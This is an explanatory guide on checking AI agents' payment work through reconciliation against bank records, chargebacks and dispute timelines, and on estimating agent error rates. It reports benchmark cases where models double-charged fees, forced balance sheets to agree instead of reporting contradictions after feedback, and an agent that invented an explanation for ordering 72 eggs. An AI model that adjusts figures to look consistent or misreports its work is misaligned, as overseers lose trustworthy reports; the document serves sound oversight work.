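A shop can check whether the agent's recorded refunds took place by looking up each one at the bank. To check whether the agent recorded every payment, the shop has to look up each of the bank's payments in the agent's record. Zhao notes that the auditing standard ISA 315 treats these as separate properties, occurrence and completeness. A shop that does only the first check will never find a refund that the agent made but didn't record.

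Suppose the shoe shop's agent refunds some customers by bank transfer and puts the return number in the transfer's reference field. Each transfer then appears as a line on the shop's bank statement, which the shop downloads with its own login so that the agent cannot alter it.

### The procedure

The shop first chooses a period and a cut-off, say Monday to Friday, ending at midnight UTC, and applies them to both records. It also brings forward any unmatched entries from earlier weeks. Otherwise a refund that the agent sends on Friday and the bank posts on Monday would look like an error in both weeks. A program then matches the entries.

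```
reconcile(agent, bank, cutoff):
    A = agent's unmatched entries up to the cutoff
    B = bank's unmatched entries up to the cutoff
    convert amounts to cents, times to UTC, refunds to positive numbers
    replace each batched line in B with the items it contains

    # Step 1: shared identifier
    for each return number found in both A and B:
        a = all entries in A with that number
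        b = all entries in B with that number
        if the accounts paid agree, and total(a) and total(b)
                agree within the tolerance:
            match a with b
        else:
            set a and b aside as a difference to explain

    # Step 2: amount, party and date
    for each entry a left in A:
        c = entries left in B with no return number, the same customer,
            an amount within the tolerance and a date within the window
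        if c is a single entry that fits no other a:
            match a with c, and label the match "inferred"
        else if c has any entries:
            send a and c to a person

    # Step 3: what is left, in both directions
    for each entry left in A:
        if younger than the age limit: "not yet arrived"
        else: "missing from the bank statement"
    for each entry left in B:
        if its return number already has a match: "duplicated"
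        else: "missing from the agent's record"
```

Step 1 compares totals, so it can match one refund of $120 with two transfers of $70 and $50. The last check in step 3 catches a second payment that arrives a week after the shop matched the first.

Step 1 works only if the agent's software has logged the right details. To test a claim that an agent logs every external action, Zhao asks for a shared identifier and the details that determine each action's effect, such as the recipient. According to Zhao, the minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for agent authorization include the action requested but not those details. A shop with only these fields in its log might still find missing refunds, but it couldn't tell whether a refund went to the right person.

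Matches from step 2 are weaker evidence, so the program labels them. If a customer returns two pairs of $80 shoes in one week, the two refunds can't be distinguished by amount, party and date.

### Batches and tolerances

Many payment companies pay a shop one sum for a whole day's sales, less refunds and fees. Until that payment posts, genuine transactions look missing from the bank record. In Sharma's benchmark, the bank feed posts settlements in batches every 60 seconds, so a payment that settles at second 300 appears only at second 360.

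If the payment company lists what each batch contains, the program can check that the items add up and then match them one by one. Without a list, it could search for a set of open items that adds up to the payment, but such a set is poor evidence of what the batch contained because it would often fit by chance. Twenty open items can form just over a million sets (2²⁰ − 1). If the items come to less than $2,000 in total, those sets have at most 200,000 possible totals in cents, so each total has at least five sets on average.

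A loose tolerance can hide steady losses. If a shop makes 10,000 refunds a month and accepts differences of up to $1, a bug that overpays every customer by 90 cents costs $9,000 a month without producing any unmatched items. The shop can guard against this by adding up the differences it accepted, because rounding errors alone would mostly cancel out and leave a small total.

A strict tolerance creates extra work for staff. If currency conversion shifts 3% of those refunds by a cent, an exact match leaves 300 differences to explain each month, or 25 hours of work at five minutes each. People who clear hundreds of trivial differences may start clearing real ones too. For known fees, the program should calculate the expected amount and compare against that, so the tolerance doesn't have to be wide enough to cover the fee.

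Slow transfers go unmatched if the date window is too short. But if the window is a month long and a refund never went out, the program may match the agent's record of it with last month's refund to the same customer.

### Unmatched items and how long to wait

An *unmatched item* is an entry in one record with no agreeing entry in the other. The limits below are examples for a bank that usually posts transfers within a business day.

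| Class | Next step | How long "not yet arrived" is an acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet arrived | Check the statement again each business day, and send nothing new | Two business days |
| Missing from the independent record | Ask the bank what happened to the transfer, and resend only if the first attempt has failed for good | No longer acceptable |
| Missing from the agent's record | Find out who sent the transfer and whether the agent's software dropped an entry | One hour, in case the log entry is late |
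| Duplicated | Block further payments for this return, and ask the bank to recall the extra one | Not at all, since both payments have posted |
| Wrong amount | Look for a known fee or the other part of a split refund, then pay or recover the difference | Two business days if the bank shows too little, otherwise not at all |
| Wrong party | Ask the bank to recall the transfer, and check other refunds to the same account | Not at all |

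A shop could set the first limit at the age by which 99% of its past transfers had appeared. With 1,000 refunds a week, it would then investigate about ten genuine but slow transfers each week. A longer limit would reduce that number, but customers whose refunds had failed would wait longer before anyone noticed.

The age should count from the agent's first request. If it counts from the latest retry or status check, an agent that tries again every day can keep a failed refund "in transit" indefinitely.

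### Eight refunds

The following table shows one week of refunds, reconciled on Friday night.

| Return | Customer | Agent's record | Bank statement | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | Ito | $80, Monday | $80, Monday | Match |
| 4418 | Silva | $120, Monday | $70 and $50, Tuesday | Match, in two parts |
| 4419 | Khan | $60, Monday | Nothing | Missing from the bank statement |
| 4420 | Novak | $60, Tuesday | $60 and $60, Tuesday | Duplicated |
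| 4421 | Osei | $95, Friday | Nothing | Not yet arrived |
| No number | Osei | Nothing | $86, Thursday | Missing from the agent's record |
| 4423 | Brandt | $45, Wednesday | $54, Wednesday | Wrong amount |
| 4424 | Lee | $75, Wednesday | $75 to another person's account, Thursday | Wrong party |
| **Total** | | **$535** | **$535** | |

The totals agree to the cent, although only two of the eight refunds match. Novak's extra $60 offsets Khan's missing $60. The unexplained $86 and Brandt's extra $9 offset the $95 still on its way to Osei, and the payment to the wrong account doesn't affect the total. Excluding Osei's transfer, the shop has $290 of differences to explain. When the $95 posts on Monday, the totals disagree for the first time, although no new error has occurred.

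With a tolerance of $10, the program would accept Brandt's refund. It would also match Osei's $95 refund with the $86 transfer, which may have been a separate refund that a staff member sent by hand. When the $95 transfer arrived on Monday, the program would find that return 4421 already had a match and report a duplicate. The shop might then ask Osei to return money that Osei was owed.

Agents in tests have also paid out the right total in the wrong amounts. In one task in the simulated bank built by Rupawalla, an agent had to divide a partnership's assets among three partners, Ava, Ben and Cora, with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. The assets were $40,000 in cash, $19,000 in securities that the partners had already received, and an unpaid debt of $275 assigned to Ava. The debt wasn't available as cash, but it counted toward Ava's share, so Ava's cash payment should have been

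0.40 × $59,275 − $7,000 − $275 = $16,435,

where the $7,000 is Ava's part of the securities. Gemini 4 Argon got the division wrong in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven of eight, apparently because they left the debt out of the calculation. Ava received $165 too much, Ben $96.25 too little and Cora $68.75 too little. The payments came to exactly $40,000 every time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol paid the correct amounts in all their attempts.

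### Software that keeps comparing

A shop can run the comparison every hour instead of every week. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, also makes frequent comparisons. Kubernetes' *Controllers* uses the example of a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with the setting and turns equipment on or off to bring the two closer. A Kubernetes controller compares the current state with the state an operator has requested, such as three running copies of a program, and likewise acts to bring the two closer.

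A controller starts each comparison by reading the system's actual state, according to Kubebuilder's *what is a controller*, part of a guide to writing controllers. It doesn't rely on a complete history of messages. The shoe shop's equivalent is rereading the bank statement, because a message that a refund has failed may never arrive. Kopf, another toolkit for such software, recommends recalculating the actual state on a timer, including from outside systems, and storing the result. Kubebuilder's *Good Practices* adds that the controller's loop must be idempotent (safe to repeat) so it can cope with restarts and unexpected events.

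The shop should be more careful about copying how a controller corrects a difference. If Kubernetes starts an extra copy of a program, it can shut that copy down, but a shop can't simply delete a second refund. A loop that resent every missing refund would have paid Osei twice on Friday night. The shop can fully automate the comparison, but it should automate resending only where an idempotency key protects the request.

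Current state is also less informative for money. A refund that the bank paid and then took back leaves the same balance as one it never paid, but the customer may need a different message. The shop therefore has to compare individual entries as well as balances.

Kubernetes also uses labels to show which controller each object belongs to, so two controllers can create the same kind of object without deleting each other's. Similarly, if the shop's staff and its agent each put their own code in the reference field, the program can use the codes to check whether a payment like the $86 transfer came from staff.

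### Can an agent do the reconciling?

An agent can do part of the work, but models make mistakes in matching and arithmetic that ordinary programs avoid. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave models two ledgers and the rules for matching them. The model had to find the entry in the first ledger that did not reconcile with the second, or answer that there was none. The ledgers had 8, 14 or 22 entries, and the harder ones included split lines, fees, batches and date tolerances. Most problems came in three versions with small changes to the second ledger, and a model got credit only if it solved every version.

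The best score was 87.6%, from a model that reasons at length when it is unsure. A version of the same model that always answers immediately scored 42.8%. GLM-5.3 scored 69.7% at its lowest reasoning setting and would probably do better at a higher one, as it did on a sample of problems from all the benchmark's generated tasks. The team that built the benchmark also built the top-scoring model, so others need to confirm that ranking. Ordinary code is a more useful comparison. One of the researchers wrote a program to solve the task without having seen how the problems were generated, and its answers matched all 600 reference answers.

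Some models also lose accuracy when they add up their own work. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked six models to turn invoices, bank statements and other documents into bookkeeping entries and a balance sheet. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheet was exactly right in 6.7% of cases. When a fixed program computed the balance sheet from the model's own entries, it was right in 47.3%. Three other models showed gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. GPT-5 showed no gap, so newer models may have less of this weakness.

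In a follow-up, the program showed three of the models where their balance sheets disagreed with their entries and let them revise once. The share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points. But some sets of documents contradicted each other, and the correct answer for those was to report the contradiction. After the feedback, the share of these contradictions correctly identified fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 points for Qwen 3 235B and 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The test had only 23 such sets, so Gemini's drop was three sets and could be chance, while Haiku's was twelve. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that seeing the differences pushed the models to make the figures agree. An agent that has to clear a list of unmatched refunds could do the same, so its instructions should let it leave an item unexplained.

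Rupawalla also tested a task similar to the shoe shop's. The agent had to credit a customer of the simulated bank for two merchant returns, A for $9,735.62 and B for $6,479.31. The customer had already received $928.64 of return A, and the bank charged processing fees of $137.80 and $206.40. The agent could deduct the fees from the credits, or pay the credits in full and charge the fees separately. In most attempts, it deducted the fees and also charged them separately, so the customer was charged twice.

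| Posting | Fees deducted from credits | Fees charged separately | What 23 of 32 attempts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for return A | $8,669.18 | $8,806.98 | $8,669.18 |
| Fee for return A | None | −$137.80 | −$137.80 |
| Credit for return B | $6,272.91 | $6,479.31 | $6,272.91 |
| Fee for return B | None | −$206.40 | −$206.40 |
| **Customer receives** | **$14,942.09** | **$14,942.09** | **$14,597.89** |

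The customer was $344.20 short in these 23 attempts. In four more, all by Grok, the agent charged the fees twice and also overlooked the earlier refund, which was larger than the fees, so the customer ended up with too much money. All four models charged the fees twice, Grok in eight of eight attempts, Gemini and Sol in seven each, and Opus in five. Only three attempts, two by Opus and one by Sol, met every requirement of the task. This is one of 50 tasks, and the models did better on some others. For example, Opus and Sol each passed a task on applying crop payments in all eight attempts.

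Matching the agent's record against the bank's would not have revealed the double charge. The agent made four postings and the bank's ledger held the same four, so every item would have matched. Finding the error takes a third figure, the amount the customer was owed:

$9,735.62 + $6,479.31 − $928.64 − $137.80 − $206.40 = $14,942.09.

Rupawalla's grading program makes this comparison. It adds up the credits and fees, accepts either correct method and rejects a difference of one cent. The shoe shop needs the same kind of check. If the agent had logged both of Novak's refunds, step 1 would have matched them with the bank's two payments and reported no problem.

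Fixed code should apply the cut-off, convert the amounts, match identifiers, add up totals, search in both directions and count the age of each item. It should also calculate what each customer was owed from the order, earlier refunds and fees. Once people have written the rules, each of these steps has one right answer, and a program gives the same answer every time. However, a wrong rule will produce the same mistake in every refund it covers.

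The remaining items need judgement. Someone has to work out why the $86 went to Osei, perhaps by reading staff messages, or decide whether a misspelled name on a transfer refers to the right customer. An agent could do much of this reading and propose explanations. It should name the record that supports each one, so that a program can check that the record exists, shows the right amount and doesn't already explain another item. The shop's staff should decide whether to ask Brandt for $9 back, because that depends on how the shop wants to treat its customers.

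## Reversals, disputes and chargebacks as late evidence

A shop can end up paying a customer twice even when a refund matches the bank statement, because the customer can still dispute the original purchase weeks later. Card networks have a formal procedure for these disputes, with written reasons and fixed deadlines, so card payments are one of the few areas where late evidence about an agent's work arrives in a standard form.

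### From authorization to arbitration

A card payment involves the customer, the customer's bank, the card network, the shop and the *acquirer*, the company that collects card payments for the shop.

1. Authorization. The customer's bank approves or declines the payment, and the shop gets the answer within seconds.
2. Capture. The shop or its agent asks the acquirer to collect the approved amount, and the acquirer confirms that it has the request.
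3. Settlement. The customer's bank pays the acquirer, which pays the shop. The shop sees the payment's status change to "settled".
4. Refund. The shop decides to return the money. The acquirer confirms that the refund has started and reports later if it fails.
5. Dispute. The customer complains to the bank, which decides whether the complaint meets the network's conditions. If it does, the bank takes the money back and the acquirer tells the shop.
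6. Reply. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence through the acquirer.
7. Pre-arbitration. The bank and the acquirer try once more to settle the case, and either can give in.
8. Arbitration. The network decides who bears the loss.

According to *Visa chargebacks*, a guide for merchants by the payment company Adyen, the shop gets one message when the bank opens a dispute and another when the money leaves its account, usually a few days later. The shop has nine days to send evidence if the payment was processed locally in the US or Canada, and 18 days elsewhere. It can't add or correct anything afterwards. Both messages go to the shop's payment software, so the agent that handled the return learns nothing from them unless someone has connected each dispute to the action it concerns.

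In Visa cases where the customer alleges fraud, the shop gets its money back only if the customer's bank accepts the evidence or the shop wins at arbitration. If the customer instead alleges a processing error or a problem with the goods, Adyen returns the money as soon as the shop uploads its evidence, and the bank then has about 30 days to reopen the case. The status "Chargeback Reversed" is therefore final in fraud cases but provisional in the others. An agent that treats a provisional reversal as a win could be wrong, just as it could be wrong to assume that "succeeded" means the customer has the money.

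Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle* describes a similar procedure. A chargeback moves money to the customer's bank, a "second presentment" moves it back, and pre-arbitration and arbitration follow. In most cases, Mastercard first puts the chargeback on hold and asks the acquirer whether the shop can settle the matter. This request gives the shop an earlier warning, but an agent that answers for the shop by refunding every complaint could refund a customer twice.

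### How long a payment can come back

Visa's published rules give its time limits (Visa, 2024), and the dispute company Chargeflow listed the same main limits in October 2026. Mastercard's description of its procedure lists the stages but gives no number of days. The Mastercard figures below come from two pages by Chargebacks911, including *Mastercard Chargeback Process*. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services, so a shop should check these figures against Mastercard's current rules.

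US customers also have legal rights that don't depend on the networks. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Under both, the customer's bank investigates and decides. Nacha, which writes the rules for debits taken directly from US bank accounts, sets the deadlines for returning them.

| Payment | Step | Who acts | Time limit |
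|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Dispute, in most cases | Customer's bank | 120 days after processing |
| Visa | Dispute over goods not received | Customer's bank | 120 days after processing or expected delivery, but at most 540 days after processing |
| Visa | Reply, and each pre-arbitration step | Bank or acquirer | 30 days each |
| Visa | Request for arbitration | Bank or acquirer | 10 days |
| Mastercard | Reply to a chargeback | Acquirer, for the shop | 45 days |
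| Mastercard | Pre-arbitration | Customer's bank | 45 days |
| Mastercard | Request for arbitration | Customer's bank | 10 days |
| Debit card or transfer (Regulation E) | Report of an error | Customer | 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it |
| Debit card or transfer (Regulation E) | Investigation | Customer's bank | 10 business days, or usually 45 days if it credits the customer in the meantime (90 for debit-card purchases) |
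| Credit card (Regulation Z) | Report of an error | Customer | 60 days after the first statement that shows it |
| Credit card (Regulation Z) | Investigation | Card issuer | Two billing cycles, at most 90 days |
| US bank debit (Nacha) | Return, for example for lack of funds | Customer's bank | Two banking days |
| US bank debit (Nacha) | Return of a debit the consumer did not authorize | Customer's bank | About 60 days after settlement |
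| Instant payment | Recall | Nobody | None, unless the recipient agrees |

Visa's time limits run one after another, so if the bank files a consumer dispute on the last permitted day and each side uses all its time, the request for arbitration can come 220 days after the purchase (120 + 30 + 30 + 30 + 10). For goods due much later, such as furniture made to order, the request can come after 640 days (540 + 100). The shop's deadline within this period may be only nine days.

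Regulations E and Z set time limits that differ from the network's. A customer who misses the 60 days under Regulation Z may still be within Visa's 120 days. The legal period starts when the bank sends a statement, so a shop can't work out its exact dates from its own records.

Instant payments have no comparable procedure. On the US networks FedNow and RTP, a completed payment is final between the banks. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient can refuse. Consumers keep their rights under Regulation E against their own bank, for example if a thief sent the payment. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes the same limitation in x402, a protocol through which agents pay for web services with digital tokens tied to a currency. In the basic form of x402, nobody can reverse a completed payment, and a refund is a separate payment.

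An agent that pays by instant transfer will have few or no reversals on its record, whether or not it pays the right people. An overseer comparing it with an agent that pays by card could easily conclude that the first agent makes fewer mistakes. Evidence of errors in instant payments has to come from elsewhere, such as complaints or reconciliation with the bank statement.

### The end of the $80 refund

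In week six, the shoe shop's customer disputed the original purchase, although the $80 refund had arrived on day seven. If the customer had overlooked the credit and told the bank that it never came, the dispute would fall under Visa's "Credit Not Processed" category.

The customer's bank should catch this mistake. Under Visa's rules, a bank that files a dispute after the shop has issued a credit must either subtract the credit or identify it and explain why it doesn't resolve the complaint. But *Visa updates and clarifications to dispute rules language*, a notice about 2023 changes from the payment processor Forte, reports that Visa had seen more cases in which the bank did not address an earlier credit. Visa no longer accepts "credit does not apply" as an explanation.

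If the bank misses the refund, the shop has to point it out. Visa's *Credit Not Processed, Condition 13.6* tells merchants to send documentation of the credit, including its amount and date. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide* lists "Credit Previously Issued" among the grounds for a second presentment. If the shop's acquirer works like Adyen, the case could go as follows.

| Day | What happens | Shop's total payout |
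|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent requests the refund | $80 |
| 7 | The credit reaches the customer | $80 |
| 42 | The chargeback takes back the purchase price | $160 |
| 50 | The shop uploads proof of the refund and gets $80 back | $80 |
| 80 to 82 | The bank's time to reopen the case runs out | $80 |

If the shop misses the nine-day deadline, it stays at $160, because neither the refund nor the chargeback cancels the other automatically.

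The agent's log is poor proof of the refund. The customer's bank needs the refund's card network reference number, which the shop can get from its payment account. A refund by bank transfer would be harder to prove because it would not appear in the card network's records. The shop would have to show its bank statement and persuade the customer's bank that the transfer was for this purchase.

A shop can also lose the second $80 without any dispute. Merchants can sign up for a service from a Visa-owned company that automatically refunds complaints under rules the merchant sets. Adyen notes that the merchant cannot contest these refunds. If the shop's rules refund every complaint under $100, with no exception for purchases already refunded, the customer gets $80 twice.

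Visa's *Updates and clarifications to dispute rule language* reports a rise since March 2020 in cases where a travel agent and a travel provider both refunded the same customer. Visa responded by making banks wait 30 days after a cancellation before disputing payments to travel agencies, so that the agencies could find out whether the provider had already refunded the customer. Each business's own records could be correct even though the customer had been refunded twice.

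The shoe shop's refund was also correct, and whether the shop pays $80 or $160 now depends on who answers the dispute. But the agent may have contributed to the dispute by saying the money was on the card before it was. The customer might have checked that evening, found nothing and stopped looking. A message that gave the expected date might have prevented the dispute.

### What a dispute proves

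A dispute shows that a customer's bank has asked for the money back and given a reason. That reason comes from a customer who wants a refund and a bank that needs grounds the network will accept. The bank can also change the reason during the case. For example, Visa lets it name a different dispute condition after reading the shop's reply, as long as the original dispute was valid. An overseer who sorts disputes by their first code may therefore count a case under a reason that the bank later dropped.

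Visa sorts disputes into fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes. The fraud category includes purchases that customers made themselves. According to Visa, its Compelling Evidence 3.0 program helps merchants identify purchases that the cardholder took part in and later called fraudulent. Merchants can also answer a fraud claim with evidence that someone in the customer's household made the purchase, which may mean that the customer honestly didn't recognize it. Visa's guide for merchants (2023) adds that acquirers, banks and cardholders also make errors, so the merchant isn't always the cause of a dispute.

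The result of a dispute is also weak evidence about the original action. A shop can lose because it sent the wrong document or replied after the deadline. If the bank reopens a consumer dispute and the shop doesn't answer in time, Adyen treats the shop as having accepted the loss. The result of arbitration depends on which side failed to meet the network's conditions, a narrower question than whether the agent did the right thing.

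Shops can also have good reason to give up cases they might win. The loser at arbitration pays a $600 filing fee on top of the disputed amount. If the shop accepts a reopened $80 case, it loses $80. If it goes to arbitration and loses, it pays $680. With a probability p of winning, arbitration is worth it only if

$680 × (1 − p) < $80,

so p must be above about 88%. A shop that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning should pay the $80. Its records will then show a lost dispute over an action that was probably correct.

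Many errors never lead to a dispute, and customers almost never dispute errors in their favor. In the week of eight refunds reconciled earlier, the shop had $290 of differences to explain. Khan's missing $60 and the $75 that should have gone to Lee left customers with too little. Novak's second refund, the unexplained $86 to Osei and Brandt's extra $9 left customers with $155 too much. Complaints could therefore have revealed at most $135 of the $290. An agent that tends to overpay would have a low dispute rate even if it made many errors.

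Other errors never show up as disputes because the shop settles them first. For goods that never arrived, Visa requires the customer to try to resolve the problem with the merchant before the bank files a dispute. If the shop sends a replacement, the agent's mistake appears only in the shop's support messages. The cases settled by the automatic refund service don't enter the merchant's dispute count either, so a shop that signs up for it will see fewer disputes the next month even if its agent works as before.

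Overseers can still learn from disputes, because each one identifies a transaction, an amount and a date, and comes from someone outside the shop. They should treat the dispute's reason code as grounds for looking at the case. For example, a claim that a credit never arrived takes a few minutes to check against the payment account. Using dispute counts to estimate an agent's error rate is harder, because it requires correcting for delay and noise.

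### When an agent is the buyer

So far the agent has worked for the shop, but agents now also buy things for customers. In July 2026, Visa (2026) announced live purchases by agents at independent European merchants, made on cardholders' instructions. If a customer disputes such a purchase, the customer's bank notifies the acquirer, which notifies the shop. The networks' procedures don't include telling the company that runs the agent, so that company may never learn of the mistake unless the customer also complains to it.

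*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa introduced rules for agents' purchases in April 2026. According to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, the rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". They also require the cardholder to define payment instructions, and order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. That matches the usual period for filing a dispute, but a case can take longer. These details deserve some caution because they come from a vendor's summary.

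TinyFish found no dispute code for agents' mistakes in either network's public guides. The card company Marqeta's list of changes for October 2026, *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), shows Visa retiring one old dispute condition, about lists of blocked cards, but includes no new condition for agents. Customers therefore have to use the existing codes, which handle some agent errors better than others.

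If the shop never delivers, the usual dispute code applies, even if an agent placed the order. Suppose instead that an agent times out, retries, and buys the same jacket twice. The customer can claim duplicate processing, but under Visa's rules the shop can respond with two receipts that show separate transactions. The shop did receive two orders, so it would probably win, and the agent's error would be recorded as a failed dispute.

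A fraud claim faces a similar obstacle. A merchant can defend itself by showing that at least three details of a purchase, such as the login, delivery address and phone number, match an earlier purchase that the customer didn't dispute. A purchase that an agent makes through the customer's own account would normally match on all three, even if the customer never wanted the item.

None of the codes fits an agent that follows its instructions badly. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* repeats an example from the law firm Goodwin, in which an agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The customer has no obvious complaint against the airline, which sold the ticket the agent asked for.

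### What counts as permission

US law was written for people who authorize payments themselves, and it is unclear how far an agent's authority extends. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming but regulation meant for humans will slow it* (2026) notes that under Regulation E a consumer can authorize a payment by "card, code, or other means", which presumably includes giving an agent a login. If a customer gives another person that access, Regulation E generally doesn't treat that person's transfers as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. If courts treat agents the same way, the bank can treat an agent's mistakes as authorized by the customer who gave it the login.

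According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), current law is clear enough about how losses are divided between customers and financial institutions, but not about how they are divided between the customer and the agent's provider when the agent exceeds its authority. Those cases would depend on what the customer said, how the agent understood it and what records exist. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) raises the related problem of how merchants can prove authorization when the cardholder did not place the order personally.

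Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, is meant to provide such records. As Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe it, AP2 uses three documents called mandates. A signed *intent mandate* records what the user wants and the spending limit, a *cart mandate* records what the agent selected, and a *payment mandate* records the charge. Anyone investigating a complaint could compare the three. If the intent mandate lists "black running shoes, size 42, up to $90" and the cart mandate lists size 44, the agent chose wrongly. If both list size 42 and size 44 arrives, the shop made the mistake.

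This comparison works only for requirements that the user wrote down. The intent mandate for the useless flight would contain the route and the budget but probably nothing about customs, so the mandates would match. Someone could also reuse a genuine mandate for a purchase it was not meant for. Mohammadkhani and colleagues cite research showing that AP2 implementations are open to this kind of replay unless the software ties each mandate to its original context. And if the agent's own software can sign for the user, the mandate may record an approval that no person gave.

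American Express has announced a different approach in which it pays for some of the mistakes. In May 2026, the terms in *The next generation of commerce* still described the cover as a future benefit for US credit cards. The agent must be registered with American Express and must send the company a record of what the customer wanted, which the customer has authenticated. The company was still developing the specification for registering agents. If a purchase differs from the recorded intent, the cover pays the price and other reasonable costs, but the customer must first try to return the item if that is possible. Claims may fail if the request was subjective, and the terms give "best" and "really nice" as examples.

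An American Express spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the program should reduce disputes because the company gives payment details only to verified agents and authenticates customers before they can use them. These checks could well reduce claims that a stranger used the card, but they seem less likely to prevent disputes that arise when a verified agent misinterprets a genuine customer's request.

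Claims under this cover would give an overseer better evidence of agent error than chargebacks do, because they are directly about whether the purchase matched the request. But the cover excludes subjective requests, so claims would not capture many poor choices, and they depend on a record that comes from the agent.

### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs he had not asked for. His agent had filled an online grocery cart from a photo of his shopping list, and he had checked out. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes their exchange from a screenshot Smith posted. The agent confirmed that it had added four cartons of 18 eggs but found no note explaining why. It suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on the list. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent said it had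 added the eggs for no reason.

As with the fees charged twice in the simulated bank, comparing the agent's record with the store's would not have revealed the error, since both presumably showed four cartons. Only a comparison with the list would have revealed it, and nobody made one until the eggs came. The agent first explained the error as a misreading of a line that did not exist, so asking an agent why it made an error is a poor way to find the cause.

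A chargeback would probably have failed, because the store delivered what Smith had checked out. Under a scheme like AP2, the result would depend on whether the list or the cart he approved counted as his intent. Checking the order against the list would have flagged all four cartons of eggs, but the cart included them. The same question applies to the American Express cover, and a grocery store may not take eggs back. An approval step helps only if the person reads what they approve, so it would have been useful for a program to highlight every item in the cart that wasn't on the list.

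### Late signals outside payments

Payments have an advantage as a source of late evidence because a reversal costs somebody money. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* argues that in code review, customer support and other fields where agents work, people can contest an agent's work, but nobody has to pay when they do. Nobody is therefore obliged to report a mistake by a deadline or respond to the report, so the evidence is less regular.

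When developers undo a change made by a coding agent, Git, the most widely used system for tracking code, by default records which change was undone, so an overseer can match the revert to the agent's exact action. But a revert doesn't always mean that the code was bad. A team may undo a sound change because it has postponed a release or because the change conflicts with someone else's work. Many errors also produce no revert, because developers often fix a bug with a new change and leave the old one in place. An overseer would find more of these errors by also looking for later changes to the same lines, though someone would have to read those changes to tell repairs from ordinary development. Reverts have no equivalent of the 120-day limit on chargebacks, since a bug that appears only at the end of the financial year can take months to surface.

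**Reopened support tickets.** A customer who finds that a refund hasn't arrived, after being told it had, may reply to the old message, which reopens the ticket and links the complaint to the agent's answer. The customer may also write a new message, phone the shop or give up. If the shop's software permanently closes tickets after a few days, a complaint about a refund that takes ten business days will always arrive as a new ticket, and the agent's reopening rate will be close to zero. The shop can find these cases by matching new tickets to old ones by customer and order number. It should also exclude replies that only say "thank you", which reopen tickets in some systems. A separate program should do the matching, because an agent that decides whether a message belongs to an old ticket controls part of the evidence about its own work.

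Some agents recommend decisions that can be appealed, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or remove a post. On appeal, a reviewer decides the case again, gives reasons, and often sees new documents. If those documents did not exist when the agent made its recommendation, a reversal doesn't show that the agent was wrong at the time. The reviewer should also see the original claim or post, not only the agent's summary of it.

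The share of appeals that succeed is weak evidence about the decisions nobody appealed. Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 insurance claims, 50 customers appeal, and reviewers overturn 40 of the refusals. The success rate is 80%, but even if the reviewers are always right, this shows only that at least 40 refusals were wrong and at least 10 were right. The agent's error rate on refusals could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, depending on how many of the other 950 refusals were wrong. Some of the customers who did not appeal may have agreed with the decision, and others may not have known they could challenge it.

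## Estimating error rates and detecting drift before outcomes are complete

Dispute rates for recent actions are nearly always too low, because many of the customers who will dispute them haven't done so yet. An overseer who compares last month's rate with last spring's will see an apparent improvement even if the agent's performance hasn't changed.

Suppose a company runs an agent that buys things for customers, and stores tell the company about every dispute. The agent made 10,000 purchases in March. These purchases form a *cohort*, which is all the actions taken in the same period, tracked together over time. Within 30 days of purchase, customers disputed 40 of them, or 0.4%.

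The company also has older cohorts whose disputes have all come in. From these it can draw an *arrival curve*, F(t), the share of eventual bad outcomes that people have reported by age t. Suppose 40% of the disputes in older cohorts arrived within 30 days, so F(30) = 0.4. If customers eventually dispute a share p of n purchases, there will be np disputes in the end, and about npF(t) of them will arrive by age t. Setting this equal to D, the number of disputes so far, and solving for p gives

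p ≈ D / (n F(t)).

For the March purchases this is 40 / (10,000 × 0.4) = 1.0%, so the company should expect about 60 more disputes.

Counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about their square root, which is 6.3 here. A rough 95% interval for the count is therefore 40 ± 12, or 0.7% to 1.3% after dividing by 4,000. Younger cohorts give much wider intervals. If only 4% of disputes arrive within three days, four disputes by then would also give an estimate of 1.0%, but with an interval from about zero to 2%. The true uncertainty is even larger when disputes come in groups, for example because one store failed to ship a whole day's orders.

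Insurers use the same idea to estimate claims for accidents that nobody has reported yet. Their chain-ladder method multiplies the current count by the growth that older cohorts showed in each later period. If disputes in older cohorts grew by a factor of 1.75 from day 30 to day 60, 1.29 from day 60 to day 90, and 1.11 after that, the 40 disputes should grow to 40 × 1.75 × 1.29 × 1.11, or about 100.

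### When the arrival curve is wrong

The older cohorts used to estimate F may consist mostly of purchases that people made themselves. Customers might take longer to dispute an agent's purchase, since they may not know about it until the statement or the parcel comes. In the following example, customers will eventually dispute 1.6% of the agent's purchases, but more slowly than customers in the older cohorts did.

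| Age in days | F from past purchases | F for the agent's purchases | Disputes so far | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 40 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 80 | 1.1% |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 128 | 1.4% |
| 120 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 160 | 1.6% |

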